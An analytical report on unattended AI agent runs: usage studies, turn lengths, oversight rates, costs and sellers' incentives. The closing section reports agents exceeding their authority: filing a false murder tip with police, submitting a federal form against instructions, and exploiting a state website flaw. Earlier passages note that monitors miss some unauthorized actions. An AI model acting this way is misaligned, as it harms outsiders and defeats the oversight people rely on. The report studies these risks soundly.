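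Commercial developers expect longer active runs as well. Lee Robinson of SpaceX, who used to work at Cursor, told a Stanford class that agents would probably work for weeks or months within six to twelve months. In the same talk, reported in 赵's *AI时代，每个新产品“不做Agent入口，就沦为其他Agent的数据*, he said that an agent looking for an answer should try the cheapest or most reliable sources first and ask the user only when everything else has failed. This saves the user's attention, but it also means that people have a reason to look at an agent's work less often as it becomes more capable.

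Robinson pointed out that if developers update their models every month and an agent works for a month, the usual ways of evaluating it may no longer apply. An always-on agent could easily outlast the model it started with. A customer who had checked its work carefully in January would then have limited grounds for trusting it in June, when a different model was using the same memory and permissions.

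### Persistent mode

OpenAI has been testing a version of Codex that would decide when to work and what to do next. Wired found the code for this "Persistent mode" in Codex's public code base in August 2026. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), Codex would "continue working until put to sleep". Existing modes stop after a few minutes or hours, even if the task is unfinished. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* noted that users already complained about Codex stopping too soon.

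Persistent mode appears in the menu where users choose how much computing the model may use for a request. Under its instructions, the agent's work isn't over when it has answered the user. The agent should create its own follow-up tasks, based on earlier conversations and what it knows about the user, and can continue them in later sessions. It may message the user without being asked, but only sparingly.

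*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), a commentary on the code, points out that the instructions describe something closer to Anthropic's cycle than to the never-pausing agent that "until put to sleep" suggests. While a task is active, the agent wakes every one to three minutes, checks whether anything has changed, and sleeps again if it has nothing to do. When progress is slow, it waits longer. Before each sleep, it records the goal, the current state, what would count as finished and the time of the next check.

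At that rate, an agent with an active task would wake between 480 and 1,440 times a day. Many of those checks would take only seconds. The commentary describes the design as suitable for work such as releasing new software, where a minute of action may be followed by ten minutes of waiting. It predicts much less success with open-ended work like writing a proposal, because the agent would soon need a person's opinion and would keep asking for it.

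The commentary also suggests comparing background agents by who decides when the agent works and who decides what it works on. With /loop, the user decides both. With a goal loop, the agent sets the pace, but the user defines what counts as finished. Persistent mode would leave both decisions to the model, within its permissions, so a user who asked for one repair could find the agent working on a different problem two days later.

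OpenAI's instructions do not give the agent wider permissions. It must get the user's approval before changing anything outside the user's own system, and the instructions state that "Persistence does not broaden that scope." *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the existing approval settings also stay in force, as does the sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections the agent can use. The sandbox matters more than the written instruction because the harness enforces it whether or not the model follows its instructions.

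The rule on outside changes protects outsiders better than it protects the user. An agent would have to ask before sending a colleague a file, but if the user has switched on auto-approve for their own machine, the rule would not stop the agent from deleting that file. In persistent mode, an agent with the same permissions would have many more opportunities to use them.

The instructions also forbid the agent to decide on its own that a monitoring task is finished. This prevents the early stopping that users complain about, but a forgotten task could continue, at the user's expense, until somebody noticed. Vaughan recommends that developers set a firm token budget for such sessions.

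The commentary is pessimistic about whether an agent can judge when to act. It cites ProAgentBench, a test based on more than 28,000 real events, in which the best model decided correctly whether to offer help only 64.4% of the time. It also cites Anthropic's finding that users approve 93% of permission requests, while an automatic reviewer misses 17% of the actions that exceed the agent's authority. Robinson, by contrast, said that models usually do better than people when both review commands in a blind test. Both may be right, since a reviewer could miss about one in six of the actions that exceed the agent's authority and still do better than people who approve almost everything.

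OpenAI has withdrawn one product that acted on its own initiative. ChatGPT Pulse, which prepared a personal briefing every morning, lasted from September 2025 until 17 June 2026. According to the commentary, it failed partly because its briefings were padded with matters that users had settled weeks before. OpenAI moved the useful parts into scheduled tasks and web monitoring, which users set up themselves. Persistent mode would again let the model start some work on its own.

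As of early November 2026, there was no sign that OpenAI had released Persistent mode. In August, the company confirmed to Wired that it was testing the mode and said it had no immediate plans to launch it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's core products, compared the public code base to a shared playground for trying out ideas, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI开始自己“找活干”？* (2026). In early September, the mode was visible in the code but still disabled on OpenAI's servers. 凤凰网科技's report on OpenAI's October updates listed voice commands for Codex, a new Windows sandbox and automatic team tasks in ChatGPT, but not Persistent mode.

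The commentary suggests that OpenAI was holding it back because of unsettled billing and the model's unreliable judgement. OpenAI has not confirmed either reason, so the delay is weak evidence that the company would restrain an agent for safety. Its customers can already buy agents that run on schedules and respond to events, but they cannot yet get an agent from Codex that keeps finding new work until they tell it to stop.

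## How long people let agents run in practice

Customers can leave an agent working for days, but they usually give it less than a minute's work. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, according to a study Anthropic published in February that covered millions of interactions. The researchers could not read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them and worked with the combined results.

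The study drew on Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, but all its figures for duration come from Claude Code. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, though people use that product almost entirely for programming. The public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude, covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work. But Anthropic sees only separate API requests and has no reliable way to join them into runs, so it sampled 998,481 tool calls and judged each one on its own.

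Although the turns are short, Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions. A typical session has about four turns, and each message from the user sets off about ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100. Most people seem to give the agent a small job, look at the result and then give it the next one.

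### One turn in a thousand

Over several months, the median turn length stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady. Only the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell to about 42.

Anthropic suggests two reasons for the dip. People coming back from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for narrower tasks at work, and the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. New users can lower the percentile even if existing users don't change their habits. Suppose 100 of 100,000 daily turns last longer than 45 minutes, and new users add another 100,000 short ones. The long turns are then one in 2,000 instead of one in 1,000, so the 99.9th percentile falls below 45 minutes. According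 to the newsletter Latent Space, the figure rebounded when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

One turn in a thousand is a poor measure of ordinary use. If these long turns were spread evenly among users, a programmer who sends 50 messages a day would see one about every four working weeks. More likely, a small group of enthusiasts has most of them. Long turns are also a small part of the agents' working time. If the other 999 turns took 45 seconds each, they would add up to about twelve and a half hours, compared with three quarters of an hour for the long one.

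For unattended work, though, the longest turns are the relevant ones, because few people worry about what an agent does in 45 seconds. There can also be many of them. At a hypothetical ten million turns a day, ten thousand would exceed the 99.9th percentile.

Newer figures from outside the AI companies are higher. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the analytics company Jellyfish, analyses Claude Code records from the spring of 2026. The median turn lasted one minute, the shortest length its method can record. The 99th percentile was 27 minutes, and the 99.9th was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's peak. Jellyfish studied different users, with newer models and a slightly different definition of a turn, so the difference doesn't mean that anyone's turns doubled in length.

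Agents did little work in some of the longest turns. In a small sample, Jellyfish found an agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another ran a check every ten minutes and produced nothing.

Jellyfish concludes that long turns are more productive because the longest 0.1% produced about 20 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) as the shortest 90%. But long turns may well be less productive per hour. If the short turns averaged two minutes, the long ones lasted at least 47 times as long and produced only about 20 times as many commits.

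### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but some of the change may just be people adjusting the default settings to their taste. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

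Interruptions are weak evidence of supervision. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, but 91% of experienced users' turns had none. Those turns look the same in the record whether the user watched closely and saw nothing wrong or was away. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

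Jellyfish tried to measure supervision more directly, as the percentage of a turn's time in which a person was actively involved. By this measure, supervision was low in 83% of the longest turns but only 9% of turns in the shortest 90%. Part of the difference comes from turn length itself, since a minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one. If only typing counts as involvement, the measure also leaves out time spent reading along.

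Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic counts these stops as a form of oversight, though it accepts that the model may be stopping at the wrong moments. The agent sits idle until somebody answers, so a customer who wants the work done overnight has a reason to discourage these stops.

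On the public API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 1,000 tool calls would include about eight such calls.

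### Bigger requests and more agents at once

OpenAI's data show a much faster change in what people ask for. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers Codex use up to June 2026 among people with individual accounts, people with accounts through an organization, and OpenAI's own staff. All of the researchers worked for OpenAI, two as paid contractors.

In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The share with at least one request that would have taken a person more than an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. These figures rely on estimates of human task time and don't measure whether the agent succeeded.

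A small model, GPT-5 mini, made the estimates by reading a sample of the conversations. To test it, Johnston and colleagues gave it 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, and compared its estimates with the average time of the five fastest solvers. The correlation was 0.65, so the estimates account for about 42% of the variation in those times. That is enough to tell small jobs from big ones. But Codeforces contests usually last two or three hours, so the test shows little about whether the model can recognise an eight-hour task. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's summary of the research, calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

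Counting users who made "at least one" large request also exaggerates the change. Suppose one request in 200 is always for more than eight hours' work. A user who makes four requests in a month has a 2% chance of making a large one, and a user who makes sixty has a 26% chance. Heavier use could have produced the whole increase without requests getting any larger. Requests probably did grow as well, given how the models changed in those months, but we can't tell from the published shares how much each factor contributed.

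The sample came from individual users who let OpenAI train on their data. Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the four weeks before 11 June, so a quarter of those Codex users is fewer than three in every thousand active individual users.

Johnston and colleagues measured running time separately, in agent-hours. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 agent-hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 agent-hours, equivalent to roughly three agents running all day, and had grown by 88% since early April. These totals include pauses of up to half an hour, so an agent that waits 25 minutes for a test result is counted as running during the wait.

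In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of OpenAI's staff had five or more agents running at once at some point, and only 10.7% never had more than one. Outside the company, about two thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time, and most of the others never ran more than two. Daily running time was also much lower outside OpenAI, although at the 99th percentile it had grown by about 25% among organizational users and 50% among individual users.

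OpenAI's own figures were soon out of date. In September, it reported that its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, or nearly 25 agent-hours for each day a researcher works. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The heaviest users pull up the September average, so it can't be compared directly with the median of 2.5 hours for the whole staff.

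### Agents that companies build for themselves

Claude Code and Codex began as tools for programmers. Programming also accounts for almost half of tool calls on Anthropic's public API, and no other field exceeds a few per cent. But a coding agent makes many tool calls per job, so a count of calls overstates software's share of the agents in use. A news report on the study therefore went too far with its headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

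For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They found agents in use in 26 fields, including finance and healthcare. Their main results cover 86 systems that already had real users. In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

A Claude Code turn also averages about ten actions, but a user can get a much longer turn by asking for more. In the systems that Pan and colleagues studied, by contrast, developers deliberately kept runs short because they considered reliability their biggest problem and were willing to give up some of the agent's capability to improve reliability.

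Two thirds of the agent systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no explicit time limit. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had agents that could work while the user did something else, and some saved up requests to process overnight.

An agent that takes only ten steps at a time can still do a lot of work unattended. One team's agents prepare requests for insurance approval so that clinicians don't have to. If a system like this handled 500 requests overnight at ten steps each, it would take 5,000 steps before anyone looked at the first result.

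The 68% figure is rough. With 86 systems, the sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way, and Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and events. Their survey closed in October 2025, before most of the models discussed here came out.

A more recent case study, *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), suggests that people still step in regularly. It covers Zafin AIOS, an agent system that worked on two software products for finance. The median request took five cycles of work, counting both the agents' and the people's, and two human interventions. On average, requests for a product that companies use to negotiate deals with clients took more cycles than requests for a pricing platform (9.4 against 6.7) but needed slightly fewer interventions (2.6 against 3). This is only one system, but it suggests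 that more work on a task doesn't always mean more help from people.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic argues from its figures that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It points out that the longest turns grew smoothly from October to January. If better models had been the only cause, turn length should have jumped at each launch. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. At the time, only one turn in a thousand lasted more than 42 minutes.

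Anthropic more or less admits that the comparison with METR adds little. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish five hours of human work in 43 minutes, so the longest turns may already have been using most of the model's ability. Among Anthropic's staff, agents succeeded more often as people intervened less, but this doesn't show that people could safely have intervened less from the start.

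The smooth growth is better evidence that habits and product design matter. A few months later, Jellyfish Research found a less steady pattern. With Opus 4.7, the 99.9th percentile rose above 150 minutes while people were first trying the model, then settled near 90 minutes, within the range for Opus 4.6. Users may have tested what the new model could do and then gone back to their usual way of working.

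The best evidence for an overhang comes from OpenAI, whose staff use Codex far more than its customers do. Johnston and colleagues argue that people with access to the same model would use it in similar ways if the model's ability alone determined use. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, get training, and share techniques with one another. Another company might not get the same results by copying those conditions, because OpenAI's staff also know the models unusually well and some may have had newer ones.

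Agents also do more per instruction for users who understand the subject. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, a message from a novice set off about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve. Much of this gap reflects the work that experts do. After controlling for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert still increased the number of actions by 9%, or about 41% in all.

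Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, think by contrast that the ten-step runs Pan and colleagues found reflect real limits on what models can do. At the company Surge AI, they gave models 150 tasks in a simulated computer parts shop, with no limit on tool calls. Even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks.

In one task, GPT-5 had to find customer messages that belonged under "returns". It retrieved all the right messages but overlooked one from a parent who wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived. A mistake like this produces no error message, so the agent probably wouldn't have corrected it by running longer. These tests date from December 2025, and models have improved considerably since.

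OpenAI's later figures, published on 18 November 2026, come closest to a direct test because they show how often agents finish real work without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the success rate on research tasks that take a human two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

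OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may not account for the whole rise. Task choice could also explain why success doesn't fall faster with length, since researchers may hand over a long task only when they think it suits an agent. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, doubling its length would have cut the October success rate from 46% to about 21%, rather than 35%.

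If researchers had left agents alone with tasks of four to eight hours, the agents would have failed about seven times in eight in March and about two times in three in October. According to OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful tasks of this length in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. So there was little work of this size that agents would have finished reliably on their own. The overhang looks larger if it includes work that agents can finish with occasional corrections, but someone has to be available to make them.

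Even so, use is growing quickly. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Part of that increase comes from more expensive models and changes to how the models and harnesses work, so the agents did not necessarily run four times as long.

### The runs that the studies leave out

Both companies' studies of their users cover interactive use, in which a person sends the agent messages, and largely leave out scheduled and scripted runs, which people are least likely to watch. Anthropic's February figures for turn length come only from interactive Claude Code sessions. Its June study also excludes non-interactive use, which it describes as "a substantial share of activity". Johnston and colleagues exclude non-interactive turns, such as those a script starts in a batch.

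| Source | Period | What it counts | Typical | High end | Scheduled and scripted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February study | Sept 2025 to Feb 2026 | Length of a Claude Code turn | 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes (99.9th percentile) | Excluded |
| Jellyfish Research | Spring 2026 | Length of a Claude Code turn | 1 minute | 94 minutes (99.9th percentile) | Not separated |
| Anthropic, June study | Oct 2025 to Apr 2026 | Actions per message | About 10 | Over 100 | Excluded |
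| Johnston and colleagues | June 2026 | Daily agent-hours of OpenAI staff | 2.5 | About 71 (99th percentile) | Excluded |
| Pan and colleagues | Apr to Nov 2025 | Steps before a person steps in | At most 10 in 68% of systems | Not given | Included, but without running times |

Anthropic's API data offer limited evidence of the missing runs. The groups of actions that Claude rated as most autonomous included routine checks on whether a system was still working, which scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Others involved sending meeting reminders or watching an inbox for urgent messages. Always-on agents do this kind of work, but Anthropic can't join the tool calls into runs, so it can't tell whether an agent did it for a minute or for months.

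If these runs were included, the web shop's always-on agent would add 40 three-minute turns a day. That is two hours of work that nobody watched, yet it would barely change the 99.9th percentile of turn length. Turn length is therefore a poor measure of this kind of use, even if a company records every run.

Interactive turns may also run unattended, since a user can send a message at 6 p.m. and go home. To measure or limit unattended work, a company would have to count the agent's working time or actions since a person last looked. Anthropic and OpenAI could already use messages and approvals as an imperfect substitute for looking in interactive sessions. In June, Anthropic said that finding a way to measure non-interactive use was a priority for future research.

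A two-hour limit would have stopped fewer than one in a thousand Claude Code turns, according to Jellyfish's figures, but it might have stopped a much larger share of the scripted jobs that run overnight. Until there are figures for those jobs, it will be easy to underestimate the effect of a limit.

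## Why companies pay for unattended work

Most people give an agent less than a minute's work at a time. Companies that leave one running unattended for hours do so largely because watching it is expensive. If an engineer checks on an agent for ten minutes every half hour during an eight-hour run, the sixteen checks take 160 minutes. At $100 an hour, they cost about $267, on top of the price of running the agent.

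### What checking costs

The agent may cost far less than that. Sixteen agents built Anthropic's C compiler over two weeks for just under $20,000. If all sixteen had run around the clock, they would have worked 5,376 agent-hours at about $3.70 an hour. They probably worked less, and if they were busy half the time, the rate was about $7.40. Eight hours at these rates would cost $30 to $60, so the engineer's checks would cost at least four times as much as the agent.

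An engineer who spends ten minutes checking each agent every half hour can check three agents and do nothing else. Checking all sixteen of the compiler's agents on that schedule, day and night for two weeks, would have taken 1,792 hours and cost about $179,000, nine times the price of the agents. An engineer with only one agent has twenty minutes free between checks. If that is too short for other work, the checks cost the full eight hours' pay, or $800.

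Some companies spend more on AI agents than on their employees. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees" (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). His team works on deep learning, so its computing bill may include much more than agents.

According to OpenAI, its median researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, and in September its researchers ran an average of nearly 25 agent-hours per working day. That works out to about $96 an hour, or $770 for eight hours. The estimate is rough because it divides a median for one month by a mean for another. Even if it is several times too high, these agents cost much more per hour than the compiler's agents did.

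The agent's price affects how reliable it must be for unattended runs to save money. Suppose the agent finishes the job nine times in ten with regular checks, and an unattended run needs one hour of review at the end, which costs $100. The company also pays for failed runs, so the cost of a finished job is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. The last column shows the success rate at which a finished job costs the same with an unattended agent as with regular checks.

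| Eight-hour run | Agent | Agent plus checks every half hour | Agent plus one review at the end | Success rate needed without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the compiler's lower rate | $30 | $297 | $130 | 39% |
| At the OpenAI researchers' rate | $770 | $1,037 | $870 | 76% |
| The same, after a 78% price cut | $170 | $437 | $270 | 56% |

A cheap agent can be worth running unattended even if it fails more often than it succeeds. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. That rate would fall just short of the threshold in the first row and far short of the one in the second.

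The 78% in the last row is the saving per solved task that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5.5 over Opus 5 on one long coding benchmark. The company says that long tasks benefit most as models become cheaper. Price cuts reduce the cost of running the agent but not the cost of the engineer who checks its work, so the case for skipping the checks gets stronger each time prices fall, even if the agent becomes no more reliable.

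The table assumes that the reviewer recognizes a failed run and that the failure does no damage. In the first row, skipping the checks saves $167. If one unattended run in twenty caused $4,000 of damage that a check would have prevented, the average loss would be $200 per run, which is more than the saving.

### What a night is worth

During the day, an engineer can take ten minutes from other work to check a run, but at night the company would have to pay somebody to stay up and do it. If a developer capped runs at one hour, after which a person had to look at the work, a run left unattended from 6 p.m. would do one hour of work by 9 a.m. instead of fifteen.

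An office that is open from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays is closed for 123 of the week's 168 hours. An agent without a cap could work for all 123 hours, while an agent with the one-hour cap could work for five, one after the office closes each weekday.

The cap also delays results. Without it, a fifteen-hour job started at 6 p.m. on Monday would be ready at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. With the cap, it would not be ready until 1 p.m. on Wednesday, even if somebody restarted the agent promptly every hour of the working day.

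A company can avoid some of this delay if it can divide the work. Fifteen agents that start at 6 p.m. can do fifteen agent-hours of work by 7 p.m., as long as none of them needs another's result. The company could also pay an engineer $1,500 to stay up for the fifteen hours. If each agent needs ten minutes of attention an hour, the engineer could supervise six, at $250 per agent. A company with staff in other time zones could do this without a night shift, but it would still have to pay them to supervise the agents.

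Some economic research supports the buyers' reasoning. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Demirer and colleagues in which AI raised productivity most when it could carry out an unbroken chain of activities. A compulsory stop every hour would break that chain.

Overnight runs are less valuable when people can't review the output fast enough. The same literature review describes another study by Demirer and colleagues, in which large gains on individual tasks led to smaller gains in finished output because people later in the process remained bottlenecks. If an agent writes fifteen hours' worth of code every night and the reviewer can get through five hours' worth a day, the backlog grows by ten hours' worth a day.

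### What long runs are worth to the seller

Under metered pricing, the customer pays for each token the model reads or writes, so a longer run brings in more revenue. The bill can also grow faster than the run, because the harness resends the whole record to the model with every tool call. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps sends about 5 million tokens in total, and a run of 200 steps sends about 20 million. Compaction and discounts for repeated text reduce this effect.

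Agents already account for most of the text that OpenAI's models write for business customers. According to Johnston and colleagues, 17.3% of users with organizational accounts used Codex in the four weeks before 11 June 2026, but Codex produced 63.3% of the output tokens from ChatGPT and Codex combined. Among OpenAI's own staff, who have no usage limits, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many.

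Under a flat subscription, each extra hour an agent runs adds to the seller's costs but not to its income. At the compiler's lower rate, an agent running nonstop for 30 days would use about $2,700 worth of tokens at list prices, more than thirteen times the price of a $200 monthly plan. The seller's own cost is presumably lower than the list price, but it also rises with running time.

In July 2025, GitHub's new charges made long sessions a better deal, while Anthropic announced weekly limits on its subscriptions. A developer that sells flat-rate subscriptions therefore has a commercial reason to limit long runs, but loses that reason once the customer pays by the token.

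By the spring of 2026, metered bills had become a problem for customers. Landymore reported that some heavy users had run up bills of more than $150,000 a month, and that Uber's engineers had already used up the company's annual AI budget with Claude Code. In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed giving engineers tokens worth about half their base salary. Uber's case shows that its engineers wanted more agent work than the company had planned to buy, but it doesn't show whether they left the agents unattended.

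In June, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Developers had begun to emphasize how much work a customer gets for the money. OpenAI, for instance, advertised GPT-5.5 as scoring higher than its predecessor with fewer tokens. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that the cost per task, rather than per token, determines what developers can charge for a model. A model that costs five times as much per token still costs less per task if it needs less than a fifth of the tokens.

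Cutting the price of a task reduces the seller's revenue unless customers order more tasks. After a 78% price cut, a customer would have to order about four and a half times as many long tasks to spend as much as before. Few people have the time to write and supervise that many requests. Agents that start on a schedule or find their own follow-up work could use more tokens without taking more of anyone's time.

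### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's accounts show how quickly its customers' spending has grown. On 26 October 2026, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) cites the filing's revenue figures, which rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), an amendment made a week after the original filing reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

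Much of the growth came from existing customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which normally means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. If that ratio applied to all customers from the third quarter of 2025, they accounted for about $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion. Over the previous year, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000, and about 250 of them had each spent more than $10 million.

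These figures combine every use of Claude, from chat to overnight runs. They are consistent with companies handing over more and more work once they start, but they would look much the same if customers had bought many short, supervised runs.

Anthropic also earns more revenue from each dollar it spends on computing and infrastructure, including the training of new models. Lorica calculates that the figure rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, however, the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity it has booked for years ahead, and to $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations.

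More use is therefore not always more profitable, even when customers pay by the token. When computing is scarce, a long run may force the company to rent expensive capacity or turn away other work. Over the longer term, though, the company has an incentive to encourage more use. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it will need enough paid work to keep those machines busy day and night.

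### Demand for agents and demand for unattended runs

Agents are popular. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as in February. About a fifth were knowledge workers rather than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Anthropic has told investors that its office agent, Cowork, spread faster than Claude Code had at the same stage.

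Popularity with office workers doesn't imply long runs. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the average non-coding user of Claude's enterprise plan spends less than $75 a month. At the compiler's lower rate, $75 would buy about 20 agent-hours, or one hour per working day. Office tasks may cost more or less per hour than a compiler, and a few people could be running agents every night while most hardly use them. Still, typical spending outside programming is too low for regular overnight work.

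Some users divide their attention among several agents. *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* reports that OpenAI told Axios over 60% of Codex users had at least two tasks going at once for part of the day, up from under half in mid-April. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Johnston and colleagues that about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once. The Axios figure may count tasks that were open at the same time, even if the agents were not both working. On either count, a user with two agents can watch only one closely, but may still be at the computer while both run.

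Academic studies offer some evidence that customers value autonomy. According to Johnston and colleagues, Yang and colleagues compared two products from the AI search company Perplexity on matched tasks. The more autonomous product did substantially more of the work and finished sooner, and people attempted a wider range of tasks with it. But in real coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected from open-source developers, users corrected their agents a great deal. People seem to want to hand over larger jobs while still being able to step in.

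The most direct evidence of demand for unattended work comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. In a guide to building always-on agents on its platform, Anthropic says that customers have started to ask how to build them into their own products, some because they want existing agents to act on their own initiative. It doesn't say how many have asked. In its S-1, Anthropic calls its agents "Virtual Collaborators" that "work alongside humans", a description that appeals to customers who don't want to leave agents unattended.

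Demand for unattended runs is real but probably concentrated among programmers, AI companies and customers with large queues of routine work. These customers may also spend the most, so a limit on run length could cost a developer a lot of revenue even if it left most users unaffected.

### Bills and disappointing returns

Many companies have saved less with AI than they hoped. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", Axios reported in June. Forty percent of them put their cost savings from AI below 10%. Bain advises companies on using AI, so it has an interest in finding that they need help. Its result covers AI in general, not unattended agents.

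Saved time reduces a company's costs only if the company finds a use for it, which may help explain the low savings. In a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues, workers who received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that they took on more or different tasks.

The research firm Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have already "pulled back because of consumption costs", and advises customers to resist long contracts. This is evidence of cutbacks, but not of how common they are. These organizations may still want unattended work, and a cheaper model might bring them back.

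Long runs make bills harder to predict because an agent can get stuck without anyone noticing. At the OpenAI researchers' rate of $96 an hour, an agent stuck from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. would spend $1,440 and produce nothing. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 21% of enterprises surveyed by the news site VentureBeat could not stop runaway spending by agents in real time.

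Agents can also spend money on things other than tokens. Gutierrez (2026) warns in a Bain brief, *AI Agents Are Spending. Are CFOs in Control?*, that agents make spending decisions in real time while financial controls lag behind. A company that can't stop an agent's spending has good reason to want a limit on it, but it could set that limit in dollars rather than hours and let the agent work all night within the budget.

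### Review moves to the morning

Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, tested how much of a research project an agent could do with little supervision. Axios reports that Hall asked Claude Code to update a five-year-old paper on voting by mail. With "not very much prompting", the agent gathered new data, ran the analyses, made the figures and tables, and drafted a new paper.

Hall then hired a graduate student to check everything by hand. The agent had not collected all the data it needed and had recorded some incorrectly. Hall concluded that the agent needed close oversight from someone at the level of a doctoral student. It had saved the labour of writing the paper, but an expert still had to go back through the finished work. For an unattended run, the $100 review cost in the earlier example may be far too low.

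A growing number of heavy users told Axios that trying to follow several fast-moving agents left them mentally exhausted. Quentin Rousseau, chief technology officer of Rootly, which makes software for handling technical failures, compared the experience to a gripping television series that "keeps you up all night". Exhaustion gives users a reason to stop watching, but the agents' mistakes will then go unnoticed until somebody reviews the work.

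### Security, liability and approval

Buyers also worry about what an unsupervised agent might do. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) cites a Salt Security report in which 49.8% of security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unauthorized action by an AI agent in the past year. The share with confirmed cases must be lower, and Salt Security sells protection against such problems. Cross also cites a study by IBM, which sells software for governing AI, in which only 37% of executives said their rules for agents could scale as they used more agents.

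Documented incidents are better evidence than these surveys. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia, submitted a federal form against instructions, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. As with deletions, requiring approval before such actions would help more than a limit on hours.

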